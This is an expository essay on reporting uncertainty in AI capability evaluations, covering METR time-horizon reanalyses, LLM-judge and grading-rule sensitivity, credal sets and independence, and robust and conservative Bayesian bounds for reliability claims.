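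| Shape of growth in ability | Mean date for a 50% horizon of 1 month | Mean date for a 50% horizon of 125 years | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Saturating | Almost never reached | Almost never reached | None |

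Averaging the linear and quadratic mean dates for the 125-year horizon gives about April 2031. That is two months before the linear model's 95% interval begins, so a crossing by then has a probability of less than 2.5% under that model. It is also 16 months later than the quadratic model's mean. April 2031 is the right expected date for someone who gives the two shapes equal weight, but a reader who saw only that date might plan around it without learning how unlikely a crossing by then is under the linear model.

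Averaging is even harder with the saturating model, which puts most of its probability on the horizon never reaching 125 years. An average that gives any weight to "never" is not a date, but a table can still list "almost never" in that model's row.

The fit column does not show which shape is best. The reanalysis scores each shape by predicting each data point from the others and adding up the natural logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the actual outcomes. The scores differ by at most about 6 points, which the author treats as a tie. A reader who turned the scores directly into weights would instead strongly favor the top-scoring shape, because a gap of 6 points means odds of about 400 to 1. The gap shrinks to about 3 points, or 20 to 1, when the fit includes METR's older data. A fit column should therefore include standard errors, as this one does, or readers may mistake noise for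 a decisive difference.

Even if one model clearly predicted better than the others, it would have done so only on data from the past few years. According to METR's note on limits, changing one parameter in a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050. That parameter sets how far growth outpaces an exponential, and there is little data on it.

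The same reanalysis claims that METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long. The claim depends on which of two definitions is used. The "typical" horizon is the task length at which an AI system has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance on a randomly picked task of that length. The two are equal at 50%, but at 80% the marginal horizon is much shorter, because hard tasks lower the success rate more than easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's figure was about 15 minutes, and the reanalysis gives 21 minutes for the typical horizon and 0.8 minutes for the marginal one.

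METR staff objected in the comments. One pointed out that METR's curve is already closer to the marginal definition, because METR fits it to every attempt at every task of a given length, including hard ones, and never computes an average difficulty. The author agreed that it had been wrong to call METR's figure typical. A statistician who works with METR had built a separate Bayesian model, also using the marginal definition, and got 80% horizons for recent AI systems about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the reanalysis had exaggerated how much difficulty varies by pooling tasks that humans had completed with tasks whose lengths were only estimates.

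These objections seriously weaken the claim of a tenfold error, but they don't show which figure is right. For the last AI system in the reanalysis, the estimates were about 110 minutes (typical), 42 minutes (METR) and 5 minutes (marginal). That spread is far larger than the factor of 2 among METR's own curves, and much of it comes from different meanings of "80% horizon". Rows are comparable only if every number in a column measures the same thing.

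### What holds across the reanalyses

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how human completion times enter METR's analysis. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

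Multiplying every horizon by the same factor shifts a logarithmic plot up or down but leaves its slope alone, so only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler names one possible error of this kind, which is that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people. METR's public data can't be used to test this.

The claim that the doubling time changes by less than 10% therefore holds for those variations, but not for every reasonable one. METR changed its collection of tasks in January 2026 and published the old and new estimates side by side. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports a doubling time since 2023 of 165 days with the old tasks and 131 with the new ones, a change of about 20%. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Humans had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks in the new collection that were estimated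 to take them 8 hours or more.

METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that the horizons of recent AI systems such as GPT-6 Astra are about a working week and double roughly every 3.6 months. The doubling time is again close to four months, but the working-week horizon comes from different tasks than the 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, so part of the difference between the two horizons may be due to the tasks.

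A good fit for one model is weak evidence when the table includes no rival models. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which proposes a competing hypothesis, reports that METR's original exponential trend had an R² of 0.98, meaning it accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. METR took this as strong evidence of exponential growth. The exponential also fitted much better than the straight line and hyperbola METR compared it with, but that comparison did not include milder kinds of acceleration, such as quadratic and power-law growth.

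*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares METR's logistic curve with one in which success decays exponentially with human time. Both curves rank the AI systems in much the same way and give horizons of similar magnitude, so a reader can rely on the ranking without deciding which curve is right.

### What official guidance asks for

Two government bodies have published methods that would supply most of the columns. NIST asks evaluators to adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions, and its guidance compares three ways to estimate accuracy. The first is a simple average over questions. The second, which NIST calls regression-free, also averages question scores but makes proper use of repeated attempts. The third is a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates an ability for each AI system and a difficulty for each question. The full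 publication, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), applies such methods to 22 AI systems on three benchmarks.

NIST plots the results of all three methods in one figure for one of these benchmarks, a set of hard science questions. The three methods give similar estimates of accuracy on the wider population of questions like these. The simple average has the widest intervals and the mixed model has the narrowest, but the mixed model relies on more assumptions. A reader who doubts those assumptions can use a wider interval from the same figure.

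The mixed model also recovers differences that an average score does not show. The AI systems scored about 83% both on reading simple tables and on judging logical arguments. On the table task, they were more consistent when they answered the same question again, but their success varied more from question to question.

HiBayES, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, has an eight-step workflow. Evaluators state their prior assumptions openly so that others can criticise them, and check that those assumptions imply plausible results before fitting the statistical model. After fitting, they check that the computation has settled on a stable answer. They then specify further statistical models of increasing complexity and compare them using WAIC, a score that estimates how well each would predict new data.

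Luettgau and colleagues analyzed 11,650 attempts at GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants. On most tasks, the AI systems either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. A statistical model that gave each task its own probability of success predicted the results better than either a similar model without that feature or a simpler one that ignored how much reasoning effort the AI system used.

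The seventh step is to select the best-fitting model, and the eighth is to draw conclusions from it. By then the evaluator has the assumptions, checks and scores to fill a table with one row per model, so publishing every row would take almost no extra work. Selecting one model is reasonable when it predicts far better than the rest, as on GAIA. When several are nearly tied, as with METR's curves and growth shapes, selecting one brings back the over-confidence that model averaging was meant to prevent.

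### Judges and graders

Some of the most consequential assumptions come before any statistics, in the rules for scoring an AI system's answers. Social scientists handle such choices with multiverse analysis, in which they analyze the data under every defensible combination of choices and report all the results. A specification curve plots those results in order of size and marks which choices produced each one.

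Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, did something similar for LLM judges, language models that decide which of two answers is better. GPT-4.1 judged answers by GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to the same 500 prompts under eight sets of instructions, one for each combination of three choices. The instructions gave the usual criteria or ones that put accuracy first, asked for reasoning before the verdict or only a label, and described the task as coding assistance or gave no description. A score of 50 is a draw, and higher scores favor GPT-4.1 mini.

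| Instructions to the judge | Score | Outcomes that differ from the default | Outcomes that change on a plain rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 53.5 | – | 21.2% |
| Default, with description | 53.9 | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| Accuracy first | 53.0 | 26.9% | 19.3% |
| Accuracy first, with description | 53.1 | 28.2% | 19.3% |
| Label only | 49.4 | 41.6% | 5.6% |
| Label only, with description | 49.9 | 37.7% | 7.0% |
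| Accuracy first, label only | 49.5 | 46.6% | 2.0% |
| Accuracy first, label only, with description | 49.7 | 44.3% | 3.4% |

The eight scores average 51.5, a slight lead for GPT-4.1 mini. The rows show that it leads whenever the judge reasons first and does not lead when the judge gives only a label. Most of the change comes from ties, which rise from 18.5% of outcomes under the default instructions to 43.5% under the plain label-only instructions.

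The last column separates the effect of the instructions from noise. Putting accuracy first changes 26.9% of outcomes, but about 20% would have changed if the judge had run again under the same instructions. Only 131 of 496 prompts kept the same outcome in all 17 runs. An evaluator who wants to rank two AI systems can tolerate this, because the changes mostly cancel. But someone who uses individual verdicts to flag unsafe answers can't rely on most of them. Yorke recommends that evaluators choose a small set of alternative instructions in advance, run each more than once, and report changes in both the overall score and the individual outcomes.

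Grading rules can matter even when no judge is involved. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) examines what benchmarks do when an AI system answers a multiple-choice question without clearly choosing an option. One benchmark picks whichever option is spelled most like the system's answer. When an AI system was asked whether a part was defective, it replied that the object was a nail, and the grader counted this as a correct "Yes".

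This rule gave the AI system Pixtral-12B a score of 65.6%, while marking unclear answers wrong gave it 44.4% on the same answers. The gap was 22 points for another system and zero for the three systems that always gave a clear letter. Hasan and Lwowski want benchmarks to report results under at least two rules, along with the share of answers that don't follow the format.

Such rows can all be wrong, even when they agree. On 110 unclear answers from the two systems that rambled, the spelling rule marked 72% correct and the strict rule none. People who read the answers found that 17% contained the correct answer in words. A table of the two rules' results would have shown that the score was uncertain, but not what the correct score was.

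### Long tables, selective quotation and near-duplicates

Each added choice multiplies the number of rows in the table. Combining METR's logistic curve and its 11 alternatives with three yes-or-no choices (whether to include public tasks, correct for noise, and cap task length) would give 96 rows for a single AI system. Ten yes-or-no choices alone would give 1,024. Few readers will study a table that long, and an evaluator who shortens it has to decide what they see. One solution is to print the claims that hold in every row, then the rows with the most extreme results, and put the full table in an appendix.

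A long table also lets readers quote selectively. A company advertising Claude Opus 4.6 could cite METR for a horizon of 12 hours, while a critic could cite METR for 5.2 hours, and both figures are genuine. The evaluator can be selective too, by leaving out the one model in which a favored claim fails and then reporting that the claim holds in every model. Choosing the rows before seeing the results, as Yorke advises, guards against such omissions. Selective quotation is harder to prevent, though a range in the headline makes a single quoted figure look odd.

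Near-duplicate models mislead readers who count rows. Four of METR's 11 alternatives are versions of the logistic curve it started with, so their agreement with it is much weaker evidence than agreement among five unrelated curves would be. The growth forecasts have the same problem. The power-law model allows for slowing growth, but when fitted to the data it accelerates, much as the quadratic model does. Equal weight on the linear, quadratic and power-law rows gives an average date of December 2030 for the 125-year horizon. If the two accelerating models share half the weight and the linear model gets the other half, the average moves to May 2031, even though the evidence is the same.

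Adding a copy of a model can't change whether a claim holds in every row, but an evaluator can raise a proportion such as "nine models out of ten" by adding variants of the models that agree. However, when a claim must hold in every row, a single far-fetched row can defeat it, so the choice of the model set matters more.

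## Can a set of probability distributions keep what an average loses?

A credal set represents a person's belief with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. It can contain the same distributions as a table with one row per model, but it comes with a theory of how to summarise, update and act on them together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee, with each distribution as one member's opinion. Whether a credal set can represent the belief that two checks miss faults independently depends on whether the set must include every mixture of its distributions.

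### Lower and upper probabilities

The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. If the set contains only the two models of the checks, the lower probability of a double miss is 0.01 and the upper probability is 0.25. The lower and upper expectations of a quantity are its smallest and largest expected values over the set.

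The standard rule for new evidence is to update each distribution separately by Bayes' theorem and drop any that gave the evidence a probability of zero. Suppose the test suite misses a fault. The probability that the reviewer will miss it too is still 0.1 in model 1 and 0.5 in model 2, so the lower and upper probabilities don't change. The same evidence raised the reviewer's miss rate in the model average from 0.30 to 0.43 because it shifted weight towards model 2, whereas the set assigns no weights to its models.

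The rule keeps a model in the set even when it predicted the evidence very badly. If 250 of the next thousand faults get past both checks, model 1 stays in the set and still predicts 0.01. De Campos and Moral (1995), in *Independence Concepts for Convex Sets of Probabilities*, trace the problem to the rescaling step in Bayes' theorem, which discards how well each distribution predicted the evidence. They describe another rule that keeps this information. A cruder remedy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* credits to Gärdenfors and Sahlin, is to rate each distribution's reliability and ignore those below a threshold.

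The philosopher Isaac Levi used sets of probability distributions because he thought that evidence often fails to support any one number. In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (1985), he discusses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is 1/3, but Levi permits every value from 0 to 2/3 for black. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single distribution fits both preferences, since the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the reverse. Levi's set allows both. He argues that even a perfectly self-aware agent should sometimes decline to pick a number, in answer to a strict Bayesian who might say that these people do have one exact distribution and just can't introspect it.

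The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book gave imprecise probability its name, started from the prices at which people would bet. Orthodox theory assumes that every bet has one fair price, at which you would either buy or sell. Walley allows a gap between the highest price you would pay and the lowest you would accept. For a ticket worth $100 if both checks miss, an evaluator with the two-model set would pay up to $1, sell for $25 or more, and do neither at prices in between.

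### How the mixtures get back in

The convex hull of a set is the set together with all mixtures of its members. Most of the theory works with the hull. Levi defines a state of belief as a convex set, and according to Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty* (2007), Walley's theory requires convexity too. For the two checks, the hull contains all of these distributions and everything between them:

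| Weight on model 2 | Probability of a double miss | Each check's miss rate | Miss rate squared | Covariance of the misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The checks are independent only in the first and last rows, which represent the two models. Taking the convex hull adds back the average of the two models, along with every other weighted average of them.

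De Campos and Moral prove in general that if two variables are independent in every member of a convex set, then at least one of the variables must have the same distribution in every member. For two checks, this follows from the formula for the gap between the probability of a double miss and the product of the miss rates. Mixing two distributions preserves independence only if at least one check has the same miss rate in both. For this to hold for every pair in the set, one check must have the same miss rate in all the members. So no convex set can represent uncertainty about both miss rates together with certainty that the misses are independent.

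A reader of the hull also can't tell which models went into it. In the single model described earlier, half of all faults are hard and the checks tend to fail together. Its distribution for the next fault is the equal-weight average, so adding it to the model set doesn't change the hull. An evaluator who considered only models with independent checks would therefore publish the same hull as one who also included this model.

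This matters when measurements come in. If the developer finds that the test suite misses 30% of real faults, that contradicts both of the original models, and a developer who has the list of two will see that the list is wrong. But the hull contains one distribution that fits the measurement, the average, which gives a double miss a probability of 0.13. If the checks are independent and each misses 30%, the true probability is 0.09.

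Publishing only the lower and upper probabilities loses even more. Couso and Miranda (2018) point out in *Introduction to imprecise probabilities* that different sets can share the same lower and upper probabilities, and that the convex hull need not be the largest of them. For example, suppose both checks miss a fault with probability 0.13, only the test suite misses it with probability 0.22, only the reviewer misses it with probability 0.12, and neither misses it with probability 0.53. This distribution gives every event a probability between the lower and upper probabilities for the two-model set. But the test suite now misses 35% of faults and the reviewer 25%, whereas in both models the checks miss equally often. Ordinary averaging would have preserved that equality, because it is linear in the probabilities.

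### Levi's case for the hull

Levi had two main reasons for wanting convex sets. One was about suspending judgement. If you are torn between two distributions, he argued, their weighted averages "have all the earmarks of potential resolutions of the conflict", and someone who is still undecided shouldn't rule out a resolution in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says Levi never clearly explains why weighted averages, and only those, count as resolutions. It also calls it puzzling that a resolution could drop a judgement of independence that both sides shared.

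His other reason, which is harder to dismiss, is that a set and its hull have the same lower and upper expectations, because averaging preserves bounds on expected values. They also give the same preferences between any two options, since "X has a higher expected value than Y" is such a bound. Nobody could tell from a person's choices between pairs of options whether that person's beliefs included the mixtures. In *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures* (2000), Cozman concluded that requiring independence in every member was excessive, since two people with the same lower and upper expectations should count as having equivalent beliefs.

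### The bets of Kyburg and Pittarelli

Kyburg and Pittarelli disagree. Their "set-based Bayesianism" keeps the original set, whether or not it is convex, and they use their pair of coin bets to argue that a bettor who replaces the set with its convex hull will lose money. The bettor buys a ticket from an opponent for $13 that pays $100 if both tosses are heads, and sells the opponent a ticket for $25.50 that pays $150 if the tosses are heads then tails. Both prices are fair at the averaged odds.

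| Result | Opponent's gain |
|---|---|
| Two heads | −$112.50 |
| Heads, then tails | $137.50 |
| Anything else | −$12.50 |

The opponent's expected gain per round is 250(p − 0.1)(0.5 − p) dollars, where p is the true chance of heads. The gain is zero at p = 0.1 and p = 0.5, and between them it peaks at $10 when p = 0.3.

If 0.1 and 0.5 are the only candidates, the bets therefore fail, and so would any other set of bets. Any bet that is fair at the averaged odds has an expected gain of zero when averaged over the two models, so it can't favor the opponent in both.

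If the bettor thinks the chance could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, the mistake is putting all the weight on the two ends. If the bettor spreads the weight evenly over the range instead, the fair prices become $10.33 and $29.50. The opponent then expects to gain $3.33 a round if the chance is 0.3 but to lose $6.67 if it is 0.1 or 0.5. These odds still violate independence, because they give two heads a probability of 0.103 and independence would require 0.09. So a bettor can post odds from the hull of independent distributions without expecting a loss at every possible bias.

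Appealing to the long run is also a problem because it assumes that the bettor keeps posting the same odds whatever happens. A bettor who gives 0.1 and 0.5 equal weight and then sees two heads should raise the weight on 0.5 to 0.96 and the price of the first ticket from $13 to about $24. After two tails, the price should instead fall to $6.66. If the bettor's candidates cover the whole range, enough tosses will bring the odds close to the true chance, and the expected loss will shrink towards zero.

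If the true chance is 0.3, a bettor whose only candidates are 0.1 and 0.5 will still lose on average after learning from the tosses. The weight will concentrate on 0.5, which fits the tosses better, and the prices of the two tickets will settle near $25 and $37.50. The opponent will still expect to gain $10 a round, even though the bettor's odds now make the two tosses independent. Kyburg and Pittarelli observe that against independent odds the opponent's expected gain, calculated from those same odds, is zero. But this holds for any odds, independent or not, when each ticket is priced at its expected value under those odds. Their opponent gains because the model set leaves out the truth or the weights ignore part of it.

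### Choosing among more than two options

Kyburg and Pittarelli's better argument is that the hull can change the verdict when there are three options. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane built a full theory on this observation. They call an option admissible if it has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution in the set (Levi's term is E-admissible), and they study the choice function, which picks the admissible options from any menu.

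In their example, two medical experts assess a patient who may have an allergy. Expert 1 puts the probability of an allergy at 0.4 and of a sunny day at 0.2. Expert 2 puts them at 0.6 and 0.8. Both regard the allergy and the weather as independent. Treatment 1 works only if the patient has no allergy, and treatment 2 works only if there is one. The third option, for a fee of 0.01, is to give treatment 2 if it is sunny and treatment 1 if it is cloudy.

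| Option | Expected utility, expert 1 | Expected utility, expert 2 | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Pay to let the weather decide | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Neither expert would pick the third option from this menu, so it is inadmissible for the set containing only their two distributions. It is admissible in the convex hull of that set, because the equal mixture ranks it first. Pairwise comparisons don't reveal this difference, because expert 2 ranks the third option above treatment 1 and expert 1 ranks it above treatment 2, so neither treatment alone eliminates it.

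Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that any two different sets of distributions lead to different choices from some menu, and their proof shows how to build that menu. An evaluator can be tested for whether their set includes the average for the two checks by offering them $13 for certain or one of four tickets. The first ticket pays $100 if both checks miss, the second pays $76.47 if only the test suite misses, the third pays $76.47 if only the reviewer misses, and the fourth pays $24.53 if neither misses. Under the average, each ticket is worth $13. Under any other distribution, at least one ticket is worth more, because some outcome must be more probable than in the average. The fourth ticket is worth $19.87 in model 1, and the first is worth $25 in model 2. An evaluator who holds only the two models will therefore never take the $13, but one who holds their hull, which includes the average,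 may.

Cozman gives a test for independence itself, based on an unpublished example of Seidenfeld's. It uses two prices, α and β, between 0 and 1, for a $1 bet that the test suite misses a fault. There are five options:

- do nothing
- buy the bet at price α, on the understanding that it is off unless the reviewer misses too
- sell the bet at price α on the same terms
- buy the bet at price β, on the understanding that it is off if the reviewer misses
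- sell the bet at price β on the same terms

If the checks are independent in every distribution in the set, then for any two unequal prices the chooser will reject at least one option. The test suite has the same miss rate whether or not the reviewer misses, and that rate can't equal both α and β, so one of the four bets is always better than doing nothing. But if the set contains a distribution in which the checks are dependent, some pair of unequal prices matches the two conditional miss rates exactly. All five options are then worth zero under that distribution, all five are admissible, and the chooser rejects none. For the hull of the two models this happens, for example, at prices of about 0.433 and 0.243, which are the test suite's miss rates in the average when the reviewer misses and when the reviewer doesn't. With only the two models in the set, the chooser rejects doing nothing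 at those prices too. (A real questionnaire could never go through every pair of prices. The test shows that the difference between the two states of belief has consequences for action.)

The theory also has axioms for choice. Under these axioms, a rejected option can't become acceptable just because options are added to the menu, other rejected options are deleted, or one of its rivals is improved. Seidenfeld and colleagues show that the choices from any set of distributions, convex or not, obey the axioms. They also show that any choices that obey the axioms come from some set, though in the general theorem each distribution is paired with a utility function. Cozman complains that the axioms aren't simple to state, but he accepts that the theory gives independence in every distribution a basis in behavior, which he had earlier thought it lacked. Later papers have reworked the axioms. One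 of them, *Interpreting, axiomatising and representing coherent choice functions in terms of desirability* (2019), derives its axioms from judgements about which options are desirable.

Levi was right about pairs of options but wrong to infer that the hull is harmless. This doesn't make the hull a mistake. Someone who thinks the two experts are equally likely to be right should pay for the weather report, because a sunny day raises the probability that expert 2 is right from 0.5 to 0.8. Paying for it seems absurd only to someone who thinks their own beliefs must also satisfy the independence that both experts claim.

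I think the two sides are mostly answering different questions.

Levi reads a credal set as a list of the probabilities that an evaluator would be willing to bet on. Such a list includes 0.13, and Kyburg and Pittarelli themselves grant that any odds within the range are reasonable for a single bet. A credal set can also list hypotheses about how the AI system and its checks really behave, one of which is true. In that case 0.13 doesn't belong, because the share of faults that get past both checks isn't 13% in any candidate model. An evaluator's model set is a list of this second kind, so it should leave out mixtures of its models unless the evaluator has a separate reason to include them.

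### Three kinds of independence

People who work with credal sets have proposed about a dozen definitions of independence, so the word "independent" in a report could mean any of them unless the report specifies which. Three of these definitions matter most here.

| Kind of independence | What it requires | Does it hold for the two listed models? | Does it hold for their hull? |
|---|---|---|---|
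| Strict, or complete | The checks are independent in every distribution in the set | Yes | No |
| Strong | The checks are independent at every corner of the set (every distribution that isn't a mixture of others in it) | Yes | Yes |
| Epistemic | Learning either check's result leaves the lower and upper expectations for the other unchanged | Yes | Yes |

Strict independence is the per-model guarantee that the evaluator wanted to report. Cozman's *Independence for Sets of Full Conditional Probabilities, Sets of Lexicographic Probabilities* calls it complete independence. Of the three kinds of independence, it is the only one that rules out any dependent distribution in the set, and the only one that taking the convex hull destroys.

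Strong independence still holds when the set includes the equal-weight average as a serious candidate, because it depends only on the set's corners. Cozman considers strong independence the hardest of the three to justify, since it starts from a non-convex idea and then takes the convex hull for no clear reason.

Epistemic independence is the most natural of the three for convex sets, but it allows dependence even at the corners. Cozman gives an example, originally Walley's, that fits two checks which each miss between 40% and 50% of faults. The largest set that satisfies epistemic independence has six corners, and the checks are dependent in two of them. In one, each check misses 4/9 of faults and both miss 2/9, or 0.222, where independence would require 0.198. Epistemic independence can also fail when distributions are removed from the set. If the developer measures the reviewer's miss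 rate at exactly 4/9 and removes every distribution with a different rate, learning that the test suite caught a fault now lowers the reviewer's lower probability of missing it to 0.4 or less.

Epistemic independence can also fail in longer chains of reasoning. Suppose the test suite's result gives no information about the reviewer's result, and none about a third check's result once the reviewer's is known. Under ordinary, strict or strong independence, it follows that the test suite's result gives no information about the other two together, but this doesn't follow under epistemic independence.

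Strict independence, which is independence within every model, lets readers multiply miss rates within a model, but it doesn't guarantee that one check's result is uninformative about the other's. De Campos and Moral describe a set of two distributions that amounts to one model in which both checks catch every fault and another in which both miss every fault. The checks are trivially independent in each model because nothing in either model is uncertain. Yet a single miss by the test suite shows that the reviewer will miss too.

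### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism also uses credal sets. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed this theory of learning and decision-making for AI alignment research. It is meant for agents whose hypotheses are too simple to describe the world exactly. A hypothesis can leave some matters open by allowing a set of distributions, and the agent picks the policy with the smallest worst-case expected loss over that set.

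Introductions to the theory usually define a credal set as closed and convex, so it has the same limit as Levi's. It can't represent that two checks are independent while both miss rates are unknown, or that a risk is either below 25% or above 75%. This doesn't matter for the theory's own purposes, because the worst expected loss over a set is the same as the worst over its convex hull. The usual argument for convexity, which resembles Levi's, is that an observer who considers several distributions possible, and has no view about which is likelier, should consider their mixtures possible too. This argument has the same weakness as Levi's when the distributions are hypotheses about how the checks behave.

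An infra-Bayesian evaluator can get around the limit by treating each candidate model as a separate hypothesis. The theory allows a prior over hypotheses, and a hypothesis may contain just one distribution. The checks then remain independent within each hypothesis, but the evaluator is keeping track of the unknown model outside the credal sets.

### What the report has to state

For independence to survive in a credal set, the report must list the distributions and state that their mixtures are not candidates. Lower and upper probabilities aren't enough, and neither is a picture of the hull. For the two checks, the entry could read as follows:

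In model 1, the probability that both checks miss the next fault is 0.01, that only the test suite misses it is 0.09, that only the reviewer misses it is 0.09, and that neither misses it is 0.81. In model 2, each of these four probabilities is 0.25. No mixture of these two distributions is a candidate model.

When there are too many models to list, an evaluator can give a formula. For example, an evaluator who thinks the two checks miss independently at the same unknown rate p, between 0.1 and 0.5, can report the four probabilities as p², p(1 − p), p(1 − p) and (1 − p)², along with the range of p. The set is then a curve, which does not include the straight lines between its points.

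## What do worst-case bounds over priors guarantee?

The models in a credal set have no weights, so the bounds of 0.01 and 0.25 on a double miss don't narrow as evidence comes in. Robust Bayesian analysis uses weights but doesn't require exact ones. The evaluator chooses a class of priors wide enough to include every view they consider reasonable, updates each prior by Bayes' theorem, and reports the lowest and highest values of the quantity of interest, which are called robust Bayesian bounds.

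Suppose the evaluator considers any weight from 0.3 to 0.7 on model 1 reasonable. The trial results don't change these weights. With weight w on model 1, the probability of a double miss is 0.01w + 0.25(1 − w), which is 0.082 when w is 0.7 and 0.178 when w is 0.3.

These bounds change with evidence. If the next real fault gets past both checks, a weight of 0.7 on model 1 falls to 0.085 and a weight of 0.3 falls to 0.017, because this is 25 times as probable in model 2 as in model 1. The bounds for the fault after that are 0.230 and 0.246, about a sixth as far apart as before.

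The bounds guarantee that any reader who accepts the two models, and whose prior weight lies in the range, will arrive at a probability between 8.2% and 17.8%. They do not hold within either model, because the models' own figures, 1% and 25%, both fall outside them.

### Contaminated priors

A common way to build the class is to start from one prior and doubt it a little. Sivaganesan and Berger (1989), in *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations*, define the ε-contamination class as all priors of the form

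$$\pi = (1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_0 + \varepsilon\, q$$

Here π₀ is the evaluator's original prior, ε is the amount of doubt about it, and q is any prior from a chosen collection. The range from 0.3 to 0.7 is a class of this kind, with equal weights in π₀ and ε = 0.4. Each model gets a weight of at least 0.3, and the remaining 0.4 can be divided between the models in any way.

Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, studied how far the posterior probability of a claim can vary over such a class. If q can be any prior at all, the lower bound is easy to derive. Let C be the set of parameter values for which the claim is true, L(x) the probability of the data when the parameter is x, and m₀ the probability of the data under π₀. To make the claim look as bad as possible, put all of q on the value outside C that best explains the data.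 Bayes' theorem then gives

$$\underline{P}(C \mid \text{data}) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\, m_0\, P_0(C \mid \text{data})}{(1-\varepsilon)\, m_0 + \varepsilon\, \sup_{x \notin C} L(x)}$$

where P₀(C | data) is the posterior probability of the claim under π₀ alone. For the upper bound, q goes on the value inside C that best explains the data.

A small amount of doubt about the prior can leave the bounds far apart even after many tests. Suppose an AI system passes 3,000 independent tests and the evaluator's original prior is uniform over failure rates from 0 to 1. Under that prior, the posterior probability that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000 is 95%. With ε = 0.1, the lower bound on this probability is 5% and the upper bound is above 99.9%. Before the tests, the bounds were about 0.1% and 10%, so the 3,000 passes moved them much further apart.

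Statisticians call this widening dilation. It happens here because the uniform prior gives the passes a probability of only 1 in 3,001. A prior concentrated just above a rate of 0.001 gives them a probability of about 1 in 20, so even a 10% share of it outweighs the uniform part. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, study extreme cases of dilation. They concede that the worst priors depend on the data and "look nasty", but deny that these priors are isolated pathologies.

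An evaluator can narrow the bounds by restricting q, for example to distributions with a single peak, as Sivaganesan and Berger do. The evaluator then needs to justify that restriction separately.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers who assess safety-critical software, such as the protection systems of nuclear plants, often have no full prior they trust enough to use as a starting point. They may be able to justify only a single statement, such as "we are 50% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000". Conservative Bayesian inference takes such statements as constraints and finds the most pessimistic conclusion that any prior satisfying them could give. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, distinguish this from robust analysis in general, which examines the gap between the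 upper and lower bounds on the conclusion. A conservative evaluator wants to know only whether the worse bound is good enough.

In the simplest case, x is the AI system's unknown failure rate, and each value of x is a candidate model in which tests pass or fail independently. The evaluator has prior confidence θ that x is at most ε, the developers' target. (The literature also uses ε for contamination, which is unrelated.) The AI system then passes all n tests. A regulator wants to know how confident the evaluator must now be that x is at most b, a limit looser than ε.

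A failure rate of x gives n straight passes a probability of (1 − x)ⁿ, which falls as x rises. The worst prior follows from that:

- A share θ of the prior must lie at or below ε. It supports the claim wherever it lies, so it does least good where it predicts the passes least well, at ε itself.
- The remaining 1 − θ must lie above ε. Anywhere up to b it would support the claim, so it does most harm above b. The passes count against it least if it lies just above b.

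By Bayes' theorem, the least possible confidence is

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

With θ = 0.5, ε = 0.0001, b = 0.001 and n = 3,000, (1 − ε)^n is 0.741 and (1 − b)^n is 0.050, so the least confidence is 0.741 / 0.791, or about 0.94. A prior that puts probability one half on a failure rate of 0.0001 and one half on a rate just above 0.001 comes close to this bound, but no single prior attains it. Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that the bound is the limit of a sequence of priors whose upper point moves down towards b.

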